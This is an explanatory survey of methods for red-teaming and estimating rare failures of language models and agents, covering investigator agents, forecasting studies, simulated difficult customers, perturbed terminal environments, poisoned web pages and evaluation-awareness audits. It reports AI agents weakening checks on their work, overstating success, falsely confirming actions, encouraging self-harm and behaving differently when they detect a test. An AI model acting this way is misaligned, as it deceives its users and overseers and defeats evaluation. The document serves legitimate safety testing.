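Perplexity also changes with the model under test. The prompts from the Mistral attacker had a perplexity of about 9 when the tested model was Qwen and 37 when it was TinyLlama. Part of that difference comes from the conversations, since the attacker responds to what the tested model writes. Part may come from how each model splits text into tokens, which has no effect on how often people send a prompt.

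### Investigator agents

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, starts from a description of a behaviour and uses an *investigator agent*, a language model trained to write prompts that make another model show that behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. The agents produced the target behaviour every time on a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 85% of the time when the target was a false statement.

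The training rewards prompts that produce the behaviour, with extra terms for variety and fluency, where fluency again means likelihood under a language model. If all three terms had equal weight, an ideally trained agent would produce prompts in proportion to their likelihood times their chance of success. This is the failure distribution from the previous section, with a language model as the disturbance model. But in the tests on false statements, the two extra terms had weights of only 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent favours prompts that work reliably far more than the failure distribution would.

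If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million replies, an agent that sees a hundred replies to each prompt will almost never receive a reward, so it has little to learn from. A later Transluce study, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced the *propensity bound* to address this problem. The bound uses samples from a separate proposal model to give the agent a smoother reward (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*).

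In the simplest case, the proposal model writes a harmful answer, and the tester computes the probability that the tested model would write the same words. If that probability is two in a million, the tested model must answer harmfully at least that often, because other harmful answers can only add to the total. If a change to the prompt raises the probability to five in a million, the agent has made progress, even though the tested model has not yet produced a harmful answer.

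The study used the bound to train agents against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, which features Transluce, the agents found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. "Ordinary" here means realistic natural language, which is a judgement about style. The bound applies to how often the model misbehaves once it has the prompt. Schwettmann says these techniques do not show how likely the situations are in the real world.

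### Forecasting behaviour that testing has not shown

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict how the model would behave on the larger number. They drew prompts at random from a fixed source, rather than searching for bad ones, and estimated each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

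Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and in their forecast Jones and colleagues assume that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach 10^-4.5, and one in 100,000 about 10^-3.4, or roughly 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test set.

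The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The testers used small samples of these to forecast results for larger samples, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the requests. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

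| What they forecast | Their method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model too early. The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

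These experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers instead and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether more than half of the answers to the worst prompt would show the behaviour.

Many slightly risky prompts can be as dangerous as one very risky prompt, even if none of them would worry a tester individually. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

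The study's other experiment is closer to accidental failure. Claude wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions a business gives a model before customers use it, for fields such as sales and medicine. The testers then gave the model multiple-choice questions with one option in which it sought power, avoided shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. On questions where no system prompt in the test set made this option the more likely answer, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The bell curve's forecast was modestly worse, off by 0.18.

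The forecasts need no likelihood penalty because the prompts are sampled at random. But Claude generates those prompts on request, so the forecasts hold only for prompts generated that way. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when real users write differently. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or small trial releases.

### Correcting likelihood with real usage

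The most direct correction is to measure behaviour in real conversations, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does for AI agents that write software. In the SWE-chat collection, it found severe cases of agents weakening checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. In transcripts from Transluce, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Each figure is based on more than 3,600 sessions, so chance can't explain the gap. Because rates can differ this much between collections, developers need data from the people who will use their agent.

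Real conversations alone are a slow way to find very rare behaviour, because even three million conversations without a failure are still compatible with a rate of one in a million. A tester can combine them with the other methods by splitting real messages into kinds of situation and estimating

rate of harm = sum over situations of (share of conversations × average elicitation probability)

Suppose people in acute distress start one in 2,000 conversations, and the model gives a dangerous answer in one in 50,000 of those. Dangerous answers to people in acute distress would then occur in one in 100 million conversations, or ten a day for a service with a billion conversations a day. The tester must estimate the average failure rate for each situation from a random sample of messages. Using prompts found by an investigator agent would make the estimate far too high, because the agent picks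 the worst ones.

Another option is to train a language model on real messages and use its probabilities in the likelihood penalty. This model would learn common misspellings and half-finished questions, but it would still spread the probability of one common request over many wordings. The messages were also sent to an earlier product, and users will start asking for new things once they learn that a model can do them.

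### Severe answers to unusual prompts

People may write least predictably when a harmful answer would hurt them most. Someone in a psychotic episode may send disjointed messages to which any language model assigns a low probability. If those messages have a perplexity of 400 and a calm version has one of 20, ASTPrompter's reward with γ at 0.25 scores them 0.75 lower than the calm version. The toxicity terms can't offset this when the harm is graver, because each has a fixed maximum, and a crude insult and an encouragement to suicide can both score close to 1.

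The toxicity score does not measure severity. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier gave a probability of 0.987 that an answer was toxic when the model had told a user that cats can't be friends with humans. A search that maximises such a score can fill its results with harmless oddities. If it finds a dangerous answer to a disjointed message, it may rank that answer below the oddities, which is an objective miss.

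### Accidental failure and deliberate misuse

A likelihood penalty makes sense when users run into a failure by accident, because it then reflects how often that happens. But someone who wants harmful instructions chooses a prompt because it works. Even if a string of gibberish has a probability of 10^-60 under every language model, thousands of people can paste it once somebody posts it online, and its earlier likelihood doesn't predict how often they will.

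Attackers can also repeat a prompt, and one that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that an adversary who samples enough queries can make success almost certain, even when no single query works routinely. Their main experiments cover only people who do not adapt their requests to the model's answers, so a determined attacker could do better than the forecasts imply.

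For misuse, a tester has to ask how much effort an attack takes and what access it needs. One measure in Jones and colleagues' study, for example, assumes that the attacker can write the first words of the model's answer, which not every service allows. Another part of the study treats effort as a budget and forecasts whether an attacker would do better with many prompts from a less expensive model or a few from a more expensive one. The forecast was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the true difference between the options was more than a hundredfold, the forecast was right in 79% of cases.

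Fluency can still matter in tests for misuse if the service blocks text that looks like gibberish. Attackers then have to keep their prompts below the filter's perplexity limit, so the search should use the same limit. Among prompts below that limit, it should not favor the more likely ones.

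## Simulated customers: difficult users who remain believable

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that uses software tools to look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds. Its failures are usually wrong database entries rather than harmful text. Developers test these agents on customers played by a second language model. These simulated customers tend to be patient and well organised, so testers have begun to make them more difficult. If a tester goes too far, the customer never gives an order number or changes the request at every turn. Even a good agent would fail with such a customer, so developers learn little from the failure.

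*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which searches for customer behaviour that makes an agent fail and applies a validity penalty if the customer stops being believable. The penalty depends on a yes-or-no verdict from a judge, which is also a language model, whereas ASTPrompter's depended on how probable the wording was.

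### How StressSim builds a customer

Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning a kettle and a keyboard but keeping the pet bed from the same order. Three modules, all running on OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-nano, turn the goal into messages:

- The goal tracker splits the goal into sub-goals and keeps a record of which ones the agent has completed, failed or not yet attempted.
- The planner reads this record and the conversation, then decides what the customer does next: which details to give, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a mistake, and whether to stop.
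- The utterance writer turns the plan into a message, without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These can describe tactics, such as holding back a second request until the agent has dealt with the first, but they can't contain facts about the task. The benchmark supplies the database and the tools, so only the customer might be unrealistic.

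A conversation is valid only if it passes all six tests. First, the customer must state or explicitly accept every detail the agent needs, because otherwise the agent could fail simply for lack of information. The other five tests cover behaviour: the customer must sound natural, avoid self-contradiction, let the task progress after reasonable clarification, avoid excessive repetition, and genuinely pursue the goal.

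The search maximises

R = −(share of subtasks completed) − β × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

If the agent completes two of four subtasks in a valid conversation, the score is −0.5. With β at 5, the same result in an invalid conversation scores −5.5.

For each task, a language model writes a first set of planner instructions. StressSim runs one conversation with each and takes the best-scoring valid instructions as parents. The language model then reads how each parent's conversation went and writes variants meant to be harder for the agent. StressSim runs each variant once and keeps the best of the old and new instructions for the next round. The search ends after four rounds and 20 conversations.

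### Measuring repeated success

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: MultiWOZ, in which customers book restaurants, trains and hotels, and the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. A run succeeds if the final state of the database meets the customer's goal.

Their main measure is *pass^4*, the chance that four separate conversations about the same task all succeed. They ran five valid conversations per task and estimated this chance as the share of the five possible groups of four that contain only successes. A task scores 1 if all five conversations succeed, 0.2 if four do, and 0 otherwise. The published figure is the average over the 50 tasks.

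The table compares a standard simulated customer with StressSim's on τ-bench retail.

| Agent | Single success, standard | Single success, StressSim | pass^4, standard | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 0.296 | 0.112 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 0.076 | 0.000 |

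Sharma and colleagues emphasise that pass^4 fell by 69% for gemini-3.8-flash and 62% for gpt-5.6-sol. The chance of success in a single conversation fell by only 35% and 31%. For gpt-5.4-nano, pass^4 fell by 100% while the chance of success in a single conversation hardly changed. Pass^4 magnifies such changes because it requires four successes in a row. If conversations are independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^4 of 0.41, and one that succeeds 70% of the time has 0.24. Pass^4 is a fair measure of reliability, but a reader could easily mistake a 69% fall in it for a 69% fall in completed tasks.

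A customer could also cause more failures than these results show. In a separate test on gemini-3.8-flash, doubling the search to 40 conversations per task left pass^4 at 0.100 but lowered the chance of at least one success in four attempts from 0.668 to 0.568.

### Customers who ask for something unavailable

StressSim was also compared with difficult customers designed by hand. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and real chat logs to define four kinds: customers who lose patience, wander off the subject, send incomplete messages, or ask for services the agent can't provide. For the last kind, a language model adds to the customer's goal three requests that the agent's tools don't support. For example, someone booking a train might also ask for one with wheelchair access, and a diner might want the nutritional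 details of a Thai menu.

On MultiWOZ, these "unavailable service" customers hurt performance more than StressSim's did. The validity columns give the share of conversations that the judge accepted on the first attempt.

| Agent | pass^4, standard | pass^4, StressSim | pass^4, unavailable service | Validity, StressSim | Validity, unavailable service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
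| kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.384 | 0.208 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.620 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Sharma and colleagues say that the hand-written customers achieved this with clearly lower validity. That is true for the first two agents, but for gemini-3.8-flash, where the hand-written customers had their largest advantage, their validity was 0.98, higher than the standard customer's 0.92.

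Part of the advantage may come from the rules, which require StressSim to keep the customer's goal unchanged but let the hand-written customers add new requests. The success check still looks for the original booking. If a customer asks for a wheelchair-accessible train and the agent can't confirm that one is accessible, the agent may be right to wait before booking, but the check would count this as a failure. It would count booking an inaccessible train as a success, although that could leave the passenger stranded.

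The behaviour is believable, since people often ask a business for things it doesn't offer. Shim and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their own tests on MultiWOZ, where GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 92.7% to 89.3%. In the later study, gemini-3.8-flash's rate fell from 94.0% to 65.2%. The two studies used different agents and different sets of tasks, so it isn't clear why the newer model's rate fell more.

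### Does the penalty weight do anything?

Sharma and colleagues repeated the MultiWOZ search against kimi-k2.6 with different values of the penalty weight β. When they lowered β from 10 to 2, pass^4 fell from 0.420 to 0.340 and first-attempt validity fell from 0.980 to 0.900. They interpret this as the expected trade-off, in which a weaker penalty gives the search more freedom to cause failures, but β shouldn't matter in this range under their published algorithm.

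Each candidate gets one conversation, which is either valid or invalid, and the share of completed subtasks lies between 0 and 1. The possible scores are therefore:

| Conversation | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no subtasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid, all completed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Invalid, no subtasks completed | −0.5 | −2 | −10 |
| Invalid, all completed | −1.5 | −3 | −11 |

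When β is 0.5, an invalid conversation can outrank a valid one. If β is above 1, all valid conversations rank above all invalid ones, and raising it further doesn't change the order, because every invalid conversation's score drops by the same amount. β never affects the choice of parents, because only valid candidates qualify.

So something else must have produced the difference. The actual program may average several conversations per candidate, in which case β would matter. Suppose it ran four, the agent completed nothing in any of them, and one was invalid. At a β of 2, the average score would be −0.5, which beats a fully valid candidate against which the agent completes 60% of its subtasks. At a β of 10, it would be −2.5, and the candidate would lose to every valid one. But four conversations per candidate would use up the budget of 20 after five candidates, which is hard to reconcile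 with four rounds of search.

The weight β could also have an effect through the scores given to the language model when it writes variants. But a valid parent's score doesn't contain β, so this could happen only if the program used invalid parents when it had no valid ones.

Chance is the simplest explanation. Pass^4 would fall by 0.08 if four of the 50 tasks went from five successes to three or fewer. The validity figures are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they count only the first attempt at each task, so the change from 0.980 to 0.900 probably also reflects four conversations. Differences of this size appear elsewhere in the study for no obvious reason. On the airline tasks, for instance, gpt-5.4-nano had a pass^4 of zero with standard customers and 0.100 with customers who kept wandering off the subject.

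The default β of 5 gave intermediate values on both measures, which is slight evidence of a real effect, but three results fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. Sharma and colleagues could settle the question by repeating the search several times at each value of β. They could also rescore the saved conversations from one search with a β of 2 and then 10, and check whether any candidate's rank changes.

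### How reliable is the judge?

StressSim depends on the judge's verdicts, so Sharma and colleagues had two people label 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had rejected. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On final validity, κ was 0.68 between the judge and one annotator, 0.84 between the judge and the other, and 0.84 between the two annotators. The judge's agreement with the annotators was weakest on goal information, at 0.34 and 0.74, mainly because the judge rejected conversations that they accepted.

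For a failure search, the more serious error is to accept an invalid conversation, because the agent then gets the blame for the customer's behaviour. The published figures imply that the judge accepted 51 of the 100 conversations, of which one annotator rejected five (10%) and the other three (6%). These are too few to explain the main result. Even if a tenth of gemini-3.8-flash's retail conversations with StressSim were invalid and the agent failed in all of them, it would still have failed in 57% of the rest, compared with 41% for standard customers. But the error rate could be higher in StressSim's results than in the sample, because the search keeps any conversation that passes the judge and makes the agent fail, including those the judge accepted by mistake.

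The annotators also used the judge's own criteria, so their agreement shows that the judge applies those criteria much as a person would. It doesn't show that customers who meet the criteria behave like real ones. For example, in one published conversation, the customer books a restaurant table for Sunday and then asks about a time after 16:45 on Monday, without mentioning a train. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday and tells the customer so. The customer doesn't object and goes on to ask about train departures. Most people would protest if their booking were moved to the wrong day, but none of the six tests checks whether the customer notices a mistake.

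Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of gap in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting ten faults in simulated users working with agents on web apps, games and documents. Three earlier sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores even favoured users told to approve broken work over unmodified users. The team's own measures detected all ten, though the team had also chosen the faults. The best of these measures was still weak on individual conversations. It scored an unmodified conversation above a faulty one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study didn't test StressSim's judge, but it gives reason to doubt that high validity scores guarantee realistic users.

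### What happens to the rejected conversations

The pass^4 results include only valid conversations. If the judge rejects one, Sharma and colleagues discard it and try again, up to 15 times per task. This sensibly avoids blaming the agent for an impossible customer, but the results don't show how many attempts a valid conversation took. With gpt-5.4-nano on τ-bench retail, the judge accepted only 46% of first attempts by the hand-written impatient customers and 90% of StressSim's, yet both contribute five conversations per task.

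The filter may also remove genuine failures. If an agent misunderstands the customer early and the conversation ends before the customer has given every detail, the conversation fails the goal-information test and the agent's mistake is left out of the results. Sharma and colleagues could check for this by reporting how often the agent failed in the discarded conversations.

Retries are likely to matter more as tasks become more complicated. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that the share of valid simulations generally falls as a task gains sub-goals. UserLM-2.0, the best simulator it tested, produced valid conversations only 36.6% of the time when tasks had five sub-goals. StressSim's first-attempt rates of 90% or more come from a different test of validity, so they don't show that it is the better simulator.

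### Strategies that work on only one agent

The instructions that StressSim finds are mostly about timing and reference. 48% of the MultiWOZ instructions and 34% of those for τ-bench have the customer hold back a detail or a later request until a certain point in the conversation. Half of the MultiWOZ instructions have the customer refer back to something said earlier instead of repeating it.

These tactics transferred poorly to gpt-5.6-sol on τ-bench retail. Its pass^4 was 0.296 with standard customers, 0.264 with customers optimised against gpt-5.4-nano, and 0.304 with customers optimised against gemini-3.8-flash. It fell to 0.112 only when the search was run against gpt-5.6-sol itself. The tactics transferred better between the two smaller models. Customers optimised against gpt-5.4-nano lowered gemini-3.8-flash's pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.184.

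A tester therefore can't build one collection of difficult customers and reuse it for every new agent. But the weak transfer also suggests that the customers weren't simply impossible to serve, since impossible customers should have defeated gpt-5.6-sol whichever agent the search had used. StressSim instead seems to find weaknesses of a particular agent, which that agent's developers may be able to repair.

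### How real customers behave

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The people were less polite and volunteered less information. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed just those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember its order ID. The person took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three. People also complained more directly when something went wrong, whereas simulated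 customers tended to suggest another approach.

This supports StressSim's premise that standard customers are too easy, but a customer who makes agents fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. Four of the models in the study were specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. They also told GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, express doubt and push back. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

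Nobody has made this comparison for StressSim's customers. In the three conversations that Sharma and colleagues publish, no customer sends a message of three words or fewer. One asks about a return label in five consecutive messages, and another interrupts the exchange of an office chair with the words "chef's knife ready".

The human study also raises doubts about what counts as a failure. In 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failed, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those it marked as successful, the person disagreed or thought the agent had only partly succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check misses much of what customers care about. But customers can't see the database, so they may also be wrong. In one StressSim conversation, kimi-k2.6 told a customer several times that it had submitted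 a return when it hadn't, and that customer would probably have reported a success.

### Common failures and harmful ones

A valid customer may still be rare. The judge doesn't distinguish common behaviour from behaviour an agent may never meet, so StressSim's results can't show how often an agent will fail in use. To estimate that, a tester would need to know how many real customers behave this way. If 5% of a shop's customers were as difficult as StressSim's, gemini-3.8-flash's failure rate on the retail tasks would rise only from 41% to 42%. If half of them were, it would rise to 51%. Both estimates are probably too high, because StressSim tailors its customer to each task, while real customers don't choose the tactic the agent handles worst.

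The objective also does not measure harm. Sharma and colleagues' examples include an agent that cancelled a valid restaurant booking, one that exchanged a chair for an identical chair, and the one that falsely confirmed a return. The customer in the last case could miss the refund deadline while waiting for a return label that will never arrive. Each of the three counts as one failed task, as would an agent that apologised and did nothing.

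During the search, harmless failures can score higher than harmful ones. Suppose a task has five subtasks. An agent that politely does nothing scores 0, the best possible result for the search. An agent that completes four and sends the fifth refund to a stranger scores −0.8. The search would therefore keep the customer who was refused over the one whose refund went to a stranger. A tester could avoid this by scoring each wrong change to the database by its severity, instead of using the share of completed subtasks, but would first have to decide how many missed bookings are as bad as one refund to a stranger.

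## Simulated computers and tools: rating realism after the test

StressSim could vary only the customer. Agents that write software or search the web depend on much more, including files, installed programs, settings and pages written by strangers. Any of these can be a disturbance, and almost none has a known probability.

Nobody knows how often an exported table repeats its header halfway down, or what share of computers have a setting that stops the package installer from finding packages. A company could count some faults, such as timeouts, in its server logs. But *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recommends adding timeouts and incomplete replies to simulated tools, leaves the tester to set the fault rates. The failure rate found in the test then depends on the rates the tester chose.

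A language model could assign a probability to a file's text, but fluent text can still be rare in use, as with ASTPrompter's prompts. Some testers therefore change the environment first and then rate how believable the change was.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that type commands into a terminal. Each task runs on a real Linux system inside an isolated container, and a script checks the result. Their pipeline, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 to break something that a successful run relied on:

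1. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists their unstated assumptions, for example that a directory is writable.
3. It proposes changes that each break one assumption, then builds the changed system and a new reference solution.
4. AGNI keeps a change only if the new solution passes, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 passes at least one of eight fresh attempts.
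5. GPT-5.5 reviews those attempts. Every passing one must have dealt with the change, and none may have tried to cheat the check.

In one task, the agent has to count the errors, warnings and information messages in log files. The changed system stores the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files, decoded them and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 repeated the search and reported zero for all three.

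The fourth step acts partly as a plausibility penalty, because it excludes changes that no agent could cope with, the equivalent of the pedestrian who leaps out five metres in front of the car.

### What the ratings measure

GPT-5.5 then rated every change on two scales. *Occurrence plausibility* is whether the condition could arise in practice, and *realization fidelity* is how faithfully the changed system reproduces it.

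| Rating | Occurrence plausibility | Realization fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implausible, or specific to the test | Unfaithful or incoherent |
| 2 | Technically possible but contrived | Crude, with major artificial traces |
| 3 | Plausible on some systems | Simplified, but keeps the central effect |
| 4 | A recognisable real change | Faithful, with minor simplifications |
| 5 | A documented or widely recognised fault | Exact or nearly exact |

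Singh and colleagues did not use the ratings to choose which changes to keep, but they did use them to balance the final test sets. The table shows the mean ratings and the average success of seven language models.

| Source of the tasks | Changed tasks | Plausibility | Fidelity | Success, original | Success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 3.73 | 4.46 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
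| TB-Lite | 118 | 3.78 | 4.44 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Of the 345 changes, none received a 1 for plausibility, ten received a 2, 86 a 3, 222 a 4 and 27 a 5. The high ratings are not very surprising, because GPT-5.5 built the changes under instructions to keep them realistic and plausible, and then rated them itself. Each change has a single rating, and Singh and colleagues report no human ratings for comparison.

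Even an excellent judge could not convert ratings on this scale into likelihoods. A rating of 5 means that people have documented the fault, but the fault may affect only one machine in a million. Ratings also don't combine as probabilities do, so if two changes are each rated 4, we can't calculate a rating for a computer that has both.

The fall in success therefore does not predict how much success would fall on real tasks. If one real task in 50 contained a change like these, average success on the Endless Terminals tasks would drop from 84.1% to about 83.5%. The selection also affects the comparison between models, because it ensures that GPT-5.5, but not necessarily the other models, can sometimes solve each changed task.

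Most of the failures seem to come from the agents themselves. When the change was mentioned in the instructions for the Endless Terminals tasks, the models recovered 72% of the lost success on average. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 found a working alternative in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%.

### Do plausible changes cause different failures?

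Singh and colleagues do not break down success by plausibility rating, and their final test sets contain too few of the least plausible changes to estimate success on them precisely. If success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average for the ten changes rated 2 is uncertain by about 25 points either way. Comparing the 86 changes rated 3 with the 249 rated 4 or 5 could detect a difference of about 10 points.

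Singh and colleagues chose the final tasks from combinations of difficulty and plausibility, which may have removed any natural link between the two. The 892 candidates they chose from would be better evidence of whether such a link exists.

The check also ignores severity and counts each failure as one failed task. An agent that can't repair the package installer leaves behind an obvious fault that somebody will probably notice. But an agent that reports zero errors in a log full of them could persuade an engineer that a failing system is healthy.

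### Susceptibility and prevalence

Assigning a probability is even harder when the disturbance is a web page, because the page's author may want to mislead. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that search the web before answering. For each of 300 harmless questions, it added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to genuine search results, then checked whether the answer showed the harmful effect the page was meant to produce. The highest rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple set-up that searches for the user's exact question and passes the results to the model.

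That figure measures *susceptibility*, the chance of harm once the page is there. *Prevalence*, how often harm occurs in use, also depends on how often people's searches return such a page. In a sample of searches like those of ordinary users, Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top results (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When they switched on web search for 1,000 health questions, the agent's yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases.

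Multiplying 4.3% by 90.5% would be a mistake, and so would any more elaborate calculation with the two numbers. Suppose a search returns ten results and each has an independent 4.3% chance of coming from an unreliable site. About 36% of searches would then include at least one such result, and with a susceptibility of 90.5%, about a third of all answers would be harmful. The 46 changed answers suggest that this is far too high, although they came from a different model, Qwen3-8B.

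The calculation fails because an ordinary content farm is mostly shallow text and advertising, whereas the test page is designed to produce a particular harmful answer to that question. Dong and colleagues also kept only test cases in which the page had already misled a baseline agent. This makes sense for comparing agents, but it raises the success rate.

The 46 changes also don't measure a rate of harm, because the questions were obscure and unsettled, and such questions are more likely to bring up poor sources. Dong and colleagues found that the changes often moved towards accepting risky or unproven treatments, but some answers might have changed anyway. Asking the same questions twice without web search would show how many.

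Susceptibility still matters when prevalence is low, since someone can plant a page. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page. The code exposed his private key. However, their success rate gives equal weight to an answer that promotes an advertiser's product and one that leads to a loss like his.

### When the simulator makes the mistake

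The terminal study used real operating systems, and SafeSearch used mostly real search results. Many testers instead have a language model simulate the computer by writing the output each command might produce. This saves them from building the software, but an error in the simulation may then cause what looks like a failure of the agent.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured such errors in seven language models. For each of 400 commands, they gave each model the data stored in the environment, the command, and the code that carries it out. The model had to predict the message the agent would see and every change to the stored data. They ran the code to get the right answers.

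When the data should have stayed the same, the models were right at least 99% of the time. With one change, they produced a fully correct update in 36% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. With five changes, no model did so in more than 4% of cases.

These figures overstate the harmful errors somewhat. An update counts as wrong if a single timestamp differs, and a model can't determine the time without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. The decline isn't perfectly steady, because some large updates repeat one simple pattern and are easier to predict.

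The message often looks right when the data is wrong, which is more worrying for a tester. In commands with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right message in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. Suppose an agent transfers money and the simulator confirms the transfer but does not reduce the balance. The agent later sees the old balance, concludes that the transfer failed and sends the money again. The transcript shows a double payment, and a judge would probably blame the agent.

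Errors like this accumulate over a session. Even at 72%, the best score for a single change, five such commands in a row would all be right only 19% of the time if the errors are independent. In many simulated tests, the model simulating the computer has only the conversation so far to work from, without code or stored data. A tester can run the recorded commands in a real container, much as other testers replay a collision in a more detailed simulator, but that doesn't work for the email system of an invented company.

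### Models that notice the test

Realism also matters in tests of capable language models because they may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave differently, whereas collision-avoidance software behaves the same way whether or not the aircraft are real. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when a scenario seems artificial, the test will understate how often the model fails in use.

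This matters for Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An *auditor* model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. The *target* is the model under test, and a *judge* model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Petri began as a way to find harmful scenarios, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that testers have since used it to try to measure how often worrying behaviour occurs. Such a rate describes only the scenarios that the auditor wrote, so it has the same limits as SafeSearch's.

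*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reviews how often models recognize audits as tests. In one earlier study, some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. In another, the models rated the Petri audit as less realistic than a real conversation 95% of the time.

The second figure is the *realism win rate*. A model reads one audit and one real transcript and picks the more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart. The win rate measures what a model can detect when asked, which is probably more than it notices unprompted. Voiced suspicion probably understates what a model notices, because a model can be suspicious without saying so.

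Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism filter, which scores each of the auditor's actions and has the auditor revise any that score too low. Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with *critique refinement*. At each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. Each draft goes through this process twice, and then the four are compared.

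| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
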